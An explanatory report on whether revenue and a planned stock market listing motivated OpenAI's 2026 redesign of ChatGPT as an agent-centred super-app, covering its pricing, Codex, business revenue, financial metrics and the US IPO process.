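# Revenue and IPO motives behind OpenAI's June 2026 ChatGPT super-app overhaul

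## OpenAI's products, its income and how a company goes public

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. It announced its present structure in October 2025 in *Built to benefit everyone*. The business, OpenAI Group PBC, is now a public benefit corporation, meaning a company that may earn profits for its shareholders but also commits itself to a public purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose is that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, should benefit all of humanity. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, but the business still has investors who expect a return and can sell shares to the public much as any other company can.

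In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI would rebuild ChatGPT as a super-app, a single application that combines services usually offered separately (here chat, coding, agents, a browser and partner apps). The new version was meant to steer users towards products that OpenAI expected to bring in more money, ahead of a planned stock market listing. OpenAI began releasing it on 9 July. The evidence on whether income and the listing drove the redesign is mostly prices, accounts and filing dates.

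### Chatbots and agents

ChatGPT came out in late 2022 as a chatbot. The user types a question, a language model writes a reply, and the user acts on it. An agent carries out the task itself, in several steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December 2026 announcement about its "dots" assistant, includes the example of a television that has dropped $300 in price since the user bought it. A chatbot could explain price matching if asked, but the agent notices the lower price, checks the shop's policy and starts the refund request once the user approves. OpenAI offers dots on its paid Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans.

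Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. It writes and changes software from instructions, and OpenAI later extended it to other office work. *Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the overall shift as one from "asking" to "doing". It reports that agentic work through Codex makes up 99.8% of the text OpenAI's staff generate with its models each week, and that the finance department is among the heavy users. The figure is a poor guide to what ordinary customers do, because it covers employees of an AI company, who presumably don't pay list prices. It does show how much more text an agent produces than a chat. An agent runs the model repeatedly to plan, act and check, so one task can use far more computing than one answer.

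### How OpenAI earns money

For three years, most of OpenAI's revenue came from people who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, according to Muppidi, a reporter at The Information. OpenAI now also sells consumers a cheaper plan, Go ($8 a month in the United States, with advertising), and a more expensive one, Pro.

Companies buy a subscription, called a seat, for each employee who has an account. Some business plans also charge by use, so customers pay more when their staff use the products for more work. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that these charges are meant to make costs "scale with real work getting done". Business revenue, which many reports call enterprise revenue, is income from companies and other organisations rather than individual consumers.

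Software developers pay to use OpenAI's models through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the models. OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to OpenAI, at the end of July 2026 the model GPT‑5.6 Terra cost $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million tokens written, and the smaller GPT‑5.6 Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20. A job that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 would cost $1.60 on Terra and $0.16 on Luna. This kind of income is vulnerable to price cuts. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%, so a customer would have to use five times as much of it to bring in the same revenue.

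Advertising is OpenAI's newest source of income, added to ChatGPT in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) reports that Friar defended the ads at Davos that January, saying the company's mission was not only for people "who can pay". At the start of 2026, according to Muppidi, OpenAI forecast that Go would grow about 36-fold that year, to 112 million subscribers, while the number of Plus subscribers fell by 80%. Each person in the United States who moves from Plus to Go reduces subscription income by $12 a month, but OpenAI was betting that advertising to a much larger audience would more than make up for it. Friar also lists income from commerce, which means helping users choose and buy things.

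Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In early December 2026 OpenAI counted more than 100 million paying subscribers, consumer and business together, among about 1.2 billion weekly users. Faisal (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that this was roughly one in twelve. OpenAI had reported 50 million subscribers in February, but that number left out business plans, so comparing the two totals exaggerates the growth. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported over 9 million paying business users at that time. Adding them gives about 59 million payers among 900 million weekly users, so the number of payers grew by about 70% in nine months, provided OpenAI counted business users the same way both times. OpenAI still pays for the computing whenever the other eleven in twelve ask a question. It can try to recover that money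 by showing them advertisements or persuading them to subscribe.

### Five measures of a company's finances

Tern is an invented company that sells an AI writing assistant. Its monthly sales rose steadily from $1 million in January to $2 million in December, totaling $18 million for the year. Computing to answer customers' requests cost $7.2 million. Everything else (research, salaries, marketing, rent) cost $19.8 million, including $5 million of pay in shares instead of cash.

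| Term | Meaning | Tern's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What the company earned from customers over the period, before any costs | $18 million |
| Annualised revenue | Revenue of a short recent period scaled up to a year | $24 million (December's $2 million × 12) |
| Gross margin | The share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers | 60% ($10.8 million of $18 million) |
| Operating loss | The amount by which all operating costs exceed revenue | $9 million ($27 million − $18 million) |
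| Adjusted operating loss | The operating loss after leaving out some costs, here the pay in shares | $4 million |

A press report could describe Tern as a $24 million business that loses $4 million or as an $18 million business that loses $9 million, even though nobody at the company has lied.

Annualised revenue is a rate, so it exceeds the year's actual revenue when a company is growing, and it is too high if the latest month was unusually good. People in the industry often shorten it to ARR and do not always distinguish it from actual revenue. Friar, for example, writes that OpenAI's "revenue" grew tenfold from 2023 to 2025, but gives the figures in ARR, ending at more than $20 billion.

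Gross margin depends on what a company counts as a direct cost, and free users complicate that choice for a business like OpenAI's. Suppose Tern spent $3.6 million, half of its computing bill, on free users. If it books that amount as marketing, on the theory that free users are future customers, its gross margin rises from 60% to 80%. Its operating loss stays at $9 million because its total costs haven't changed. Companies also normally leave the cost of training new models out of gross margin and count it as research.

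Adjusted figures need the same care. Companies usually justify leaving out pay in shares on the grounds that it uses no cash, but it still costs existing owners because each new share reduces their stake in the company.

### The steps of a US listing

A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is the first sale of a company's shares on a public stock exchange. In the United States, a company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, before offering shares to the public, unless an exemption applies. To register, it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of that document is the prospectus, which sets out the company's business, risks and accounts for potential investors.

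Companies now often begin the process of going public with a confidential filing. Since July 2017 the SEC has accepted drafts from companies of any size for nonpublic review, under the policy in its *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). Before then, only "emerging growth companies", broadly the smaller ones, could file this way. Investors can't see the draft, and they know it exists only if the company or the press tells them. According to Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process*, the company can therefore answer the regulator, watch the market, and delay or withdraw without public scrutiny. A confidential filing commits a company to very little. When OpenAI announced its own in June 2026, it said that it had not decided on timing and that the filing "gives us the option to go public sooner", as quoted in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI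 confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026).

Lawyers and accountants at the SEC then read the draft. According to the SEC's short guide to its reviews, they may ask the company to explain, change or add to a statement, and the company revises its draft in response. The staff check whether the disclosure follows the rules, not whether the shares are a good investment, and the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* states that their review does not guarantee the document is accurate. The letters between the SEC and the company stay private until at least 20 business days after the SEC has cleared the registration, so people who buy on the first day of trading will not have read them.

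The public sees the accounts when the company files openly, which it must do at least 15 days before the road show, when managers present the company to large investors. It must publish its earlier drafts at the same time. The SEC loosened other parts of the procedure in March 2025 but kept the 15 days, as the accounting firm Grant Thornton notes. A company of OpenAI's size has to include three years of audited financial statements. The prospectus also covers how the company will use the money it raises, the lawsuits it faces and managers' explanations for changes in the results, and it may break down how much each line of business contributes. *OpenAI's Proposed IPO Opens a Trifecta of Opportunities For Them*, a June 2026 note by the research firm Forrester for corporate technology buyers, predicted that a listing would let OpenAI's customers see what it costs to train and run its models.

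During the road show, the underwriters (the investment banks that manage the sale) ask investors how many shares they would buy and at what price. They record the answers in the order book. Once the SEC has declared the registration effective, the company and its banks agree on the price, which appears in the final prospectus. Say Tern has 10 million shares and sells 2 million new ones at $20. It raises $40 million, and its valuation, the share price multiplied by all 12 million shares, is $240 million. At $25 a share, it would raise $50 million for the same stake in the business.

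On the first trading day, anyone with a broker can buy shares, and the market price may be well above or below the offering price. Few shares are available at first because founders, employees and early investors have usually agreed not to sell during a lock-up period, typically 180 days. Their gains therefore depend less on the opening price than on the share price about six months later, by which time the company will normally have published results as a public business. Listed companies report every quarter, but the SEC has proposed letting them report twice a year instead, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026). The proposal had not been adopted as of July 2026.

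### What a company may want before it lists

The SEC tells investors that the analyses used to set an offering price start with a company's revenues, customers and financial results. A company that expects to sell shares within a year or so has reason to improve all three beforehand.

Growth matters because buyers are paying for future profits. If two companies each have revenue of $18 million, and one grows by 10% a year while the other doubles every year, after three years they will have revenue of about $24 million and $144 million. Buyers know that few companies keep doubling for long, but they still raise their forecasts a lot when growth has recently sped up and lower them a lot when it has recently slowed.

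Predictable income makes those forecasts easier to believe. If 5% of monthly subscribers cancel each month, only about 54% of the original group will be left after a year, and the company has to replace the rest to keep its subscriber numbers level. A business that has signed a one-year contract for 500 seats is normally still paying in month twelve. Income from usage charges is harder to predict. It can rise quickly as customers find more for an agent to do, but it can fall just as quickly without anyone cancelling. Friar argues that use becomes "deeper and more persistent" as agents become part of daily work, and that this predictability "strengthens the economics of the platform". The argument is plausible, but Friar has an interest in making it because the job includes raising money for the company.

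A company with a higher gross margin needs less revenue to become profitable. Tern has $19.8 million of costs besides those of serving its customers. It would need $33 million of revenue to cover them at a gross margin of 60%, but only $26.4 million at 75%. Its December sales rate had nearly reached the lower figure.

A push for revenue is not by itself a sign of a coming IPO, because private investors look at the same figures as public ones. OpenAI had already raised $122 billion from private investors at a valuation of $852 billion, Ghaffary and Lipschultz reported. A listing does add a timetable, because the prospectus contains results for particular past periods, which the company can't improve afterwards. A new product that starts earning money two or three quarters before the public filing will show up in those results. If it starts only a month before, investors have to take its prospects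 largely on trust.

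## What the June 2026 reports said

On Sunday 7 June 2026, the Financial Times published a report by Cristina Criddle headlined "OpenAI plots biggest ChatGPT overhaul since launch". The subheading called the new ChatGPT "a route to higher-margin products before a potential IPO". Criddle drew on more than a dozen unnamed current and former OpenAI employees and an interview with Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of the redesign.

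Other outlets published summaries the same day. In the Reuters version, *OpenAI plans ChatGPT 'superapp' overhaul ahead of listing, FT reports*, Dey (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that OpenAI had not immediately responded. Such caveats are routine for a Sunday story and don't suggest the report was wrong, but they do mean that the Reuters story, which newspapers around the world reprint, adds no independent evidence about OpenAI's motives.

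### The plan and who described it

According to Dey, OpenAI would turn ChatGPT into a super-app with coding tools and agents over the following weeks, starting with updates to the website and mobile apps. New prompts and features would steer users towards coding tools, image generation and partner services such as Canva (design) and Booking.com (travel). Codex would get a more prominent place and more resources. The changes were part of a wider reorganisation in which OpenAI was shifting resources towards business customers and competition with Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot.

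SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s planned ‘superapp’ gets closer as one employee says ‘chat is dead’* (2026) described the overhauled ChatGPT as a gateway that might lead free users to paid products. This makes commercial sense because most Codex users are paying customers, according to the Financial Times.

These claims don't all have the same kind of support:

| Claim in the Financial Times report | Who stands behind it |
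|---|---|
| OpenAI will rebuild ChatGPT as a super-app within weeks | Unnamed current and former staff |
| It is moving resources towards business customers | Unnamed current and former staff |
| Prompts and features will steer users to coding, images and partner apps | The paper's general reporting, with no separate source in Dey's summary |
| Users will have a personal agent for life and work | Sottiaux, by name |
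| "Chat is dead" | One unnamed senior employee |
| The changes reflect a growing belief in agents | Criddle's description of opinion inside the company |
| ChatGPT becomes a route to higher-margin products before a potential IPO | The line under the headline, which has no source attached |

The accounts of a dozen current and former employees are good evidence of what the plan was, but weaker evidence of why the company's leaders chose it. Anyone working on the new interface would know roughly what it contained and when it was due, and the other accounts would probably expose one person's mistake. But few employees attend the meetings where executives weigh a product against a stock market listing, and some of the former employees may have left before the decision.

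Sottiaux, the only named insider quoted in the summaries, told the paper that OpenAI was building towards "your own personal agent that is capable of helping you", at home and at work, which users could reach from a phone, a computer or a car. This description of the product is compatible with any motive for building it.

The most widely repeated remark was "Chat is dead." The Decoder's *OpenAI says "chat is dead" and plans to rebuild ChatGPT* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App* both attribute it to the company in their headlines, although The Decoder's first sentence correctly attributes it to a single senior employee. It would have been false as a statement of company policy. After OpenAI's developer conference in late September, Sottiaux was still discussing how to merge ChatGPT's Chat mode with its newer Work mode, as 董 reported in Chinese in *重置之神”Tibo*. Even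 taken at face value, the remark supports the idea that OpenAI's staff believed in agents but has no bearing on revenue.

### A plan that OpenAI had already announced

The technology writer Siegler, in *Chat is dead*, found little new in the report apart from that quotation. This is a bit harsh, but the super-app was certainly not new. Reuters' *OpenAI to Combine ChatGPT, Codex and Browser into One Superapp* (2026) says that OpenAI confirmed the plan on 19 March, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, would temporarily oversee the product work. Fidji Simo, then chief of applications, would lead the sales team as the company prepared to market the app. Reuters quoted an organisational explanation: OpenAI had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks".

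In mid-May Brockman took permanent charge of product strategy and put ChatGPT, Codex and the API into one product organisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* quotes an internal memo, seen by Wired, in which Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all". Sottiaux, who had built Codex, became head of core product and platform for consumers, businesses and developers. Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT while it grew to more than 900 million weekly users, moved to products for businesses and critical industries.

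Those appointments are some of the better evidence that the redesign favoured Codex and business customers. OpenAI had put the executive who knew Codex best in charge of the consumer product and moved the one who knew ChatGPT's consumers best to work on sales to companies. It also planned to build on Codex, widening it to general office work before folding ChatGPT in. But OpenAI would have made the same appointments if it had simply thought Codex was its best technology.

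The Information, a technology news site, reported the merger four days before the Financial Times. On 3 June its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo discussed an article on OpenAI's decision to combine Codex and ChatGPT. *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026), a Bloomberg story, summarises that article in one sentence, which gives the merger and its timing ("in the coming weeks") but no motive. The Financial Times seems to have added the steering of users and the commercial framing. It also moved the focus away from the desktop. The March announcement was about a desktop application, and on 8 June *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks* (Chang, 2026) still described one, combining Codex, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Atlas browser. Changing the website and the mobile apps matters more for revenue, because a desktop program reaches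 only the people who install it.

### Reasons that OpenAI gave on the record

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the super-app more than two months before the Financial Times report. In its 31 March announcement of a $122 billion funding round, OpenAI (2026) argued that users want a single system, not a set of disconnected tools. It also called the app "a distribution and deployment strategy". It said people who know ChatGPT from daily life would bring it to work, making the consumer product "the front door for enterprise usage". A single product would also let OpenAI "capture more of the value created by agentic workflows", according to the announcement.

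In plain terms, OpenAI expected the super-app to turn consumers into business customers and to earn it a larger share of the value of agents. This is the closest the company came to saying that it wanted the redesign for revenue. It is limited evidence of motive, because OpenAI was addressing investors, who would expect a commercial case for any product, and it also made a case about usability without saying which mattered more. The announcement did not mention a public listing.

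Chang similarly reported that OpenAI itself presented the merger of the three products as part of a push into the business market.

Brockman played down the commercial side when asked about it directly. In the spring, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz suggested to Brockman that OpenAI had been winning with consumers and had decided to shift towards business anyway. Brockman denied that this was a move from consumers to businesses and attributed the change to "the phase of the technology". He said the models had become good enough for real work, but OpenAI lacked the computing power to pursue every use of them, so it had picked a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He mentioned money once, when he listed helping "to sustain the business" among the reasons OpenAI had released products in the past.

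Sottiaux's later interviews follow the same line. At a Paris technology conference in June, Sottiaux told Fortune about a "personal AGI" that would handle both quick questions and long tasks, with Codex as its engine. Asked why OpenAI was doing this now, Sottiaux said that an earlier agent, Operator, which could use websites on a person's behalf, had largely failed to catch on because the models were not ready (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users*). Newer models, Sottiaux said, could use many more tools and cope with ambiguous instructions. If so, OpenAI's timing depended on the models. In October Sottiaux gave another aim, to free people from their phone screens within a year (龙, *重置大神”Tibo*). Sottiaux's most commercial remark, made after the September conference, was a promise to share revenue with the makers of popular plugins, but it did not explain why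 OpenAI had rebuilt ChatGPT.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have said on the record that the listing was a reason for the overhaul, and the company's leaders played down the IPO when it came up. In Dey's story, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was not focused on the timing of a listing and would go public when it made sense. At the end of July, three weeks after the launch, Brockman told the journalist Joanna Stern that the current priorities were models and computing infrastructure, not the IPO. 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁放出狠话* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the interview, adds that Brockman rejected the term "super app" and said the goal was an AI operating system. OpenAI's March announcement had used the heading "Building an AI superapp", so executives' descriptions of the project changed with the occasion.

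These denials probably shouldn't count for much, because executives would have said roughly the same things whether or not they had the listing in mind. US securities law limits what a company may say publicly to stir up interest in its shares before offering them, so an executive preparing a listing has a legal reason to avoid the subject. Few companies would tell customers that they had redesigned a product to make it look better to shareholders anyway.

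### Reasons that insiders gave anonymously

The best evidence of a commercial purpose from inside the company is a New York Times account of the decision itself, published in April, before the Financial Times report. Three people described how Altman, Simo and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had reviewed OpenAI's projects to see which were working. According to DT Next's reprint, *High-wire act*, the executives decided to put resources into Codex "with the idea that they could sell coding tools to businesses", and to streamline parts of ChatGPT into a super-app for desktop computers.

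The article gives sales as a motive for the investment in Codex and mentions the super-app alongside it, but doesn't say that the same motive applied to the super-app. The passage about the IPO is even less clear. Insiders told the paper that the goal was to be more disciplined in the face of competition "as OpenAI prepares for a potentially blockbuster initial public offering". The insiders may have linked the discipline to the IPO, or the reporters may have added the IPO as background. The wording supports both readings equally. OpenAI declined to comment.

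Other links between the redesign and the listing come from journalists. Nolan writes that one purpose of the super-app is to convince investors that OpenAI has more to offer than a chatbot, but doesn't attribute this to Sottiaux or anyone else. The Next Web calls the May reorganisation "IPO-facing", arguing that one platform is easier to present to large investors than several apps. SiliconANGLE makes a similar point about selling investors on a "platform" story. These are sensible inferences from people who follow the industry, but all three outlets drew them from the same public facts, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence.

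### Three claims that the headlines merged

Dey's opening sentence says that OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT a super-app "to boost revenue ahead of a potential stock market listing". Those few words run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Effect:** the redesign would raise revenue.
- **Purpose:** OpenAI chose the redesign in order to raise revenue.
- **Timing:** OpenAI scheduled the redesign to suit the listing.

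Suppose Tern, the invented company with the AI writing assistant, merges its two apps because customers keep losing documents between them, and sales then rise by 10%. The merger raised revenue, but its purpose was to stop customers losing documents. Now suppose Tern merged the apps to raise sales, and would have done so in July whether or not it planned to sell shares. In that case the purpose was revenue, and the listing didn't affect the timing, even if the date was convenient for it.

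Sales figures can test whether the overhaul raised revenue. Its purpose is harder to establish, because it depends on what the decision-makers wanted to achieve, and a later rise in revenue shows only that the motive would have been reasonable. The claim about timing is harder still, because it concerns what OpenAI would have done if it had not been planning a listing. Words such as "ahead of" and "before" make this problem easy to miss, because they give only the order of two events and readers infer that one caused the other.

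Reuters and Bloomberg also drew different motives from the same Financial Times article. Dey wrote that the aim was revenue, while Goria wrote that a conviction about autonomous agents was driving the strategy. The article supports both accounts. The line under its headline is about margins and the IPO, while a sentence in the article says the changes "reflect a growing conviction within the company" that the future lies in agents.

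The outlets described the financial aim differently. The Financial Times wrote of higher margins, Reuters of revenue, and SiliconANGLE of an effort to become "more profitable", which it introduced with "It's believed" without saying who believed it. As an agent, Codex could increase revenue without being the "higher-margin" product of the headline. In an invented example, a chat subscription costs $20 a month and uses $5 of computing, while an agent subscription costs $100 and uses $60. A customer who switches from chat to the agent brings in $80 more revenue a month and leaves the company $25 more after computing costs, but the gross margin falls from 75% to 40%.

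The prospect of an IPO could also have shaped the redesign even if the new app brought in no extra revenue. If Nolan and The Next Web are right, OpenAI was partly trying to make the company easier for investors to understand, and a single app does that as soon as it launches.

### The argument in five premises

The case that revenue and the listing drove the redesign is stronger than any single quotation in its favour, because it rests mostly on circumstances. It runs as follows:

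1. The redesign steers users to Codex and business products.
2. These products earn more than chat does.
3. OpenAI needed the money.
4. The listing set a deadline.
5. No other explanation fits the facts as well.

Therefore, the argument concludes, OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT when and as it did in order to raise revenue before going public.

If the new ChatGPT sends people to Codex (premise 1) and Codex earns more per person (premise 2), then revenue should go up. The May appointments and the reported interface changes already give premise 1 decent support, though only the launched version can settle it. Premise 2 depends on what "earn" means, as the example of the two subscriptions shows.

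Premise 3 turns an expected effect into a likely motive. Companies almost always want more revenue, so the premise has to mean that OpenAI was under enough pressure to raise revenue that it changed its main product. This isn't obvious, because OpenAI had announced $122 billion of new capital in March and might have been able to wait, depending on how fast it was spending.

The claim about timing depends on premise 4. In May and June, press accounts put the listing anywhere from the end of the summer to the fourth quarter, and OpenAI said it had not decided, so the deadline was fairly loose. The super-app's schedule was also partly public by then, since Brockman had told Kantrowitz in the spring that OpenAI should ship the complete version "over the next couple of months". The confidential filing announced in June therefore can't have started the project. The listing could still have been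 a motive, because the press was already writing about a possible IPO in 2026 when OpenAI's leaders were choosing their priorities.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. The first four premises could all be true of a company that rebuilt its product because it believed in agents, or because a competitor had overtaken it. Altman's own account favors the competitor explanation. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* quotes him telling TIME in August that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps" in product direction and had fallen behind in research. A company that falls behind a competitor usually loses sales too, so this explanation overlaps with the one about revenue. Establishing premise 5 takes more than showing that money was among the reasons. The wish for revenue and a listing has to explain something about the overhaul's design or date that the other motives do not.

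## Whether Codex and business customers earn more than chat

Premise 2, that Codex and business products earn more than chat, can refer to either revenue or gross margin. There is good evidence that their customers pay more, but evidence on margins is limited, and some of it suggests that these products have lower margins than chat.

### The June figures

On 2 June, five days before the Financial Times report, OpenAI announced that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over six times as many as when its desktop app came out in February. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) adds that developers were still the largest group, but other knowledge workers made up about 20% of users and were growing more than three times as fast. The Financial Times reported that most Codex users pay and that about 2 million business customers supplied nearly 40% of OpenAI's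 revenue, a share expected to reach about 50% by the end of the year, according to IANS's *OpenAI plans major ChatGPT overhaul to turn it into 'Superapp'* (2026).

In the first quarter, ChatGPT as a whole had 55 million paying consumer subscribers among about 905 million weekly users, or 6%, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter*. But this comparison makes Codex look more lucrative than it is. People who already pay for ChatGPT get a larger Codex allowance with their plan, so they are the most likely to try it, and a Plus subscriber who starts using Codex still pays $20 a month. Codex earns OpenAI more only when people subscribe, upgrade, stay longer or pay for more use because of it.

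The 40% was also out of date. In January, Sarah Friar told CNBC that business customers were 40% of OpenAI's business and could reach 50% by year-end, as EMARKETER's *Davos turns into the enterprise AI sales showcase* reports. In April, OpenAI's revenue chief at the time, Dresser (2026), put the share at "more than 40%" in *The next phase of enterprise AI*. Friar told shareholders in August that "We entered the year at 60-40" and that business revenue had since overtaken consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The share in June was therefore probably between 40% and 50%. OpenAI forecast an even split before it confirmed the super-app in March, which suggests that it expected business revenue to catch up even without a new ChatGPT.

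Codex grew quickly throughout the year, although OpenAI changed what it was counting in July:

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | About 600,000 | Codex |
| Early March | More than 1.6 million | Codex |
| 2 April | More than 2 million | Codex |
| 8 April | 3 million | Codex |
| 2 June | More than 5 million | Codex |
| Mid-July | 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
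| Late August | About 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched with the redesign, is an agent for general office tasks. The January and August figures come from two Chinese-language Huxiu articles, *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) and *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). The second article points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the new users become high-paying business customers.

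### How OpenAI charges for Codex

Every ChatGPT plan includes some use of Codex, and the more expensive plans include more of it. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed these terms in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 was its leading model:

| Plan | Monthly price | GPT-5.5 messages to Codex per five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No figure given |
| Go | $8 | No figure given |
| Plus | $20 | 15–80 |
| Pro, lower tier | $100 | 80–400 |
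| Pro, higher tier | $200 | 300–1,600 |
| Business, standard seat | $20 on an annual contract | 15–80 |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | No fixed limit if the customer pays by use |

The ranges are wide because a message to Codex can be a request to fix one line or a task that takes the agent an hour. OpenAI may also apply weekly limits. Instead of using a plan, developers can connect Codex to an API account and pay per token.

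Subscribers who run out can wait for the next five-hour window, switch to a smaller model or buy credits. Since April OpenAI has based a task's price in credits on the number of tokens it uses. In early December OpenAI's rate card for business plans charged 50 credits per million tokens read by the model GPT-6.2 Sol and 250 per million written. Cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and can reuse, cost 2.5 credits per million. That discount matters for agents because they reread the same files and their own earlier steps many times in a task. At those rates, a Codex task that reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads 800,000 cached ones and writes 20,000 costs 5 + 2 + 5 = 12 credits. That is about 48 cents, based on the software vendor Morph's figure of 4 cents per credit.

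OpenAI estimates that a typical Codex task on this model takes 2 to 15 credits, or 8 to 60 cents. Chat on the same model falls within that range, at 10 credits per message for companies that pay in credits, though messages to the simpler Instant option are unlimited. The difference in revenue comes mainly from volume. A person can type only so many questions in a day, but an agent can keep working while its user is away, and the user can run several tasks at once.

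According to the rate card, Codex costs an average of roughly $100 to $200 per developer per month. A standard Business seat costs $20, so a company that pays for Codex by use spends five to ten times as much on each developer as it would on a seat alone. At that average, every million developers would bring in $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion a year. This is probably the best direct evidence for premise 2, though it comes from guidance meant to help customers budget, and OpenAI warns that actual costs vary a lot. It also doesn't cover accountants or marketers, who may give an agent much less to do.

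OpenAI has also used Codex to sell individuals more expensive plans. On 9 April it launched the $100 Pro tier, with five times as much Codex use as Plus, for what it called "longer, high-effort Codex sessions", according to the technology news site Thurrott. By December there was also a $500 tier. Most people have little reason to pay that much for ordinary chat, since a $20 subscription already lets them ask more questions than they are likely to have.

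At the same time, OpenAI made it cheaper for companies to start. In April it cut the annual-contract price of a Business seat from $25 to $20 a month and began offering Codex-only seats with no fixed fee, billed by token usage. OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) explains that small groups could run a trial and then expand. The company accepted less per seat in the hope of earning more from usage. On 24 June it stopped offering new pay-as-you-go seats on Business plans but let customers keep the ones they had.

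### What Codex itself brings in

OpenAI has shared user numbers for Codex much more freely than dollar figures. PYMNTS, citing The Information, lists Codex, business sales and advertising tests among the things that helped drive first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion. In July, Friar and the chairman, Bret Taylor, credited the company's momentum to Codex, ChatGPT Work and the GPT-5.6 models, Quartz (2026) reported. Neither account separates Codex from the rest, which would be hard to do because if someone pays $20 a month and uses both chat and Codex, OpenAI has to decide how much of the $20 belongs to each.

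OpenAI clearly expected a lot from coding. Altman told WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code* (2026) in March that coding was "one of these rare multitrillion-dollar markets". He had a product to sell, but his forecast had some support from sales of Anthropic's Claude Code, which passed $14 billion in annualised revenue by June, according to Huxiu. OpenAI's leaders could therefore see that customers would spend heavily on a coding agent before they knew whether those customers would choose Codex.

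### Revenue per customer

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). If 40% of that, or about $2.7 billion, came from 2 million business customers, they averaged $1,340 each for the quarter. The other $4 billion, spread over roughly a billion users, comes to about $4 each. On these figures, a business customer brings in more than 300 times as much revenue as a consumer.

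That ratio is arithmetically correct but doesn't reliably show which product earns more, because it compares organisations with people. A business customer may be a two-person design studio or a bank with thousands of seats. The 40% figure also dates from January, not the second quarter. At 50%, the same calculation gives $1,675 per business and a little over $3 per consumer. Most of the billion consumers pay nothing, and the $4 average combines them with a much smaller number who pay $24, $60 or $300 a quarter.

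Comparing paying people with paying people is fairer. The first quarter suits this better, because OpenAI's count of 9 million paying business users was published on 2 April and the count of 55 million paying consumers covers the same months:

| First quarter of 2026, assuming a 40% business share | Business | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.28 billion | $3.42 billion |
| Paying users | 9 million | 55 million |
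| Revenue per paying user, per quarter | About $253 | About $62 |
| Revenue per paying user, per month | About $84 | About $21 |

The gap shrinks from more than 300-fold to about fourfold. The consumer result is close to the $20 price of Plus, which is some evidence that the inputs are roughly right.

OpenAI's revenue of $84 a month per business user is well above the price of a seat. If all 9 million business users had paid $25 a month, they would have brought in $675 million over three months, less than a third of business revenue. The rest presumably came from more expensive Enterprise contracts, usage charges and the API. API customers may have no ChatGPT seats, so $84 overstates what OpenAI earns from a typical office worker with an account.

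Business customers also seem to stay longer. The research firm PitchBook (2026) puts OpenAI's one-year retention at 88% for business customers and 59% for subscribers. PitchBook still marks OpenAI down on retention, because investors in listed software companies look for enough growth in remaining customers' spending to exceed the revenue lost from those who leave.

None of these numbers measures Codex revenue, which only partly overlaps with business revenue. A freelance programmer on a $100 Pro plan may count as a consumer, while an insurer that uses the API to answer customers' letters counts as a business even if nobody there has opened Codex. The figures for business customers support what premise 2 claims about those customers, and the figure of $100 to $200 per developer supports what it claims about Codex.

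### The cost of serving agents

Whether the Financial Times was right to call these products "higher-margin" depends on what they are compared with. OpenAI's overall "compute margin", the share of revenue left after paying to run the models for paying users, was 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*. Its adjusted gross margin for 2025 was 33%, down from 40% the year before and short of a 46% target, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated it at around 30% and noted that other software businesses typically have 70–80%.

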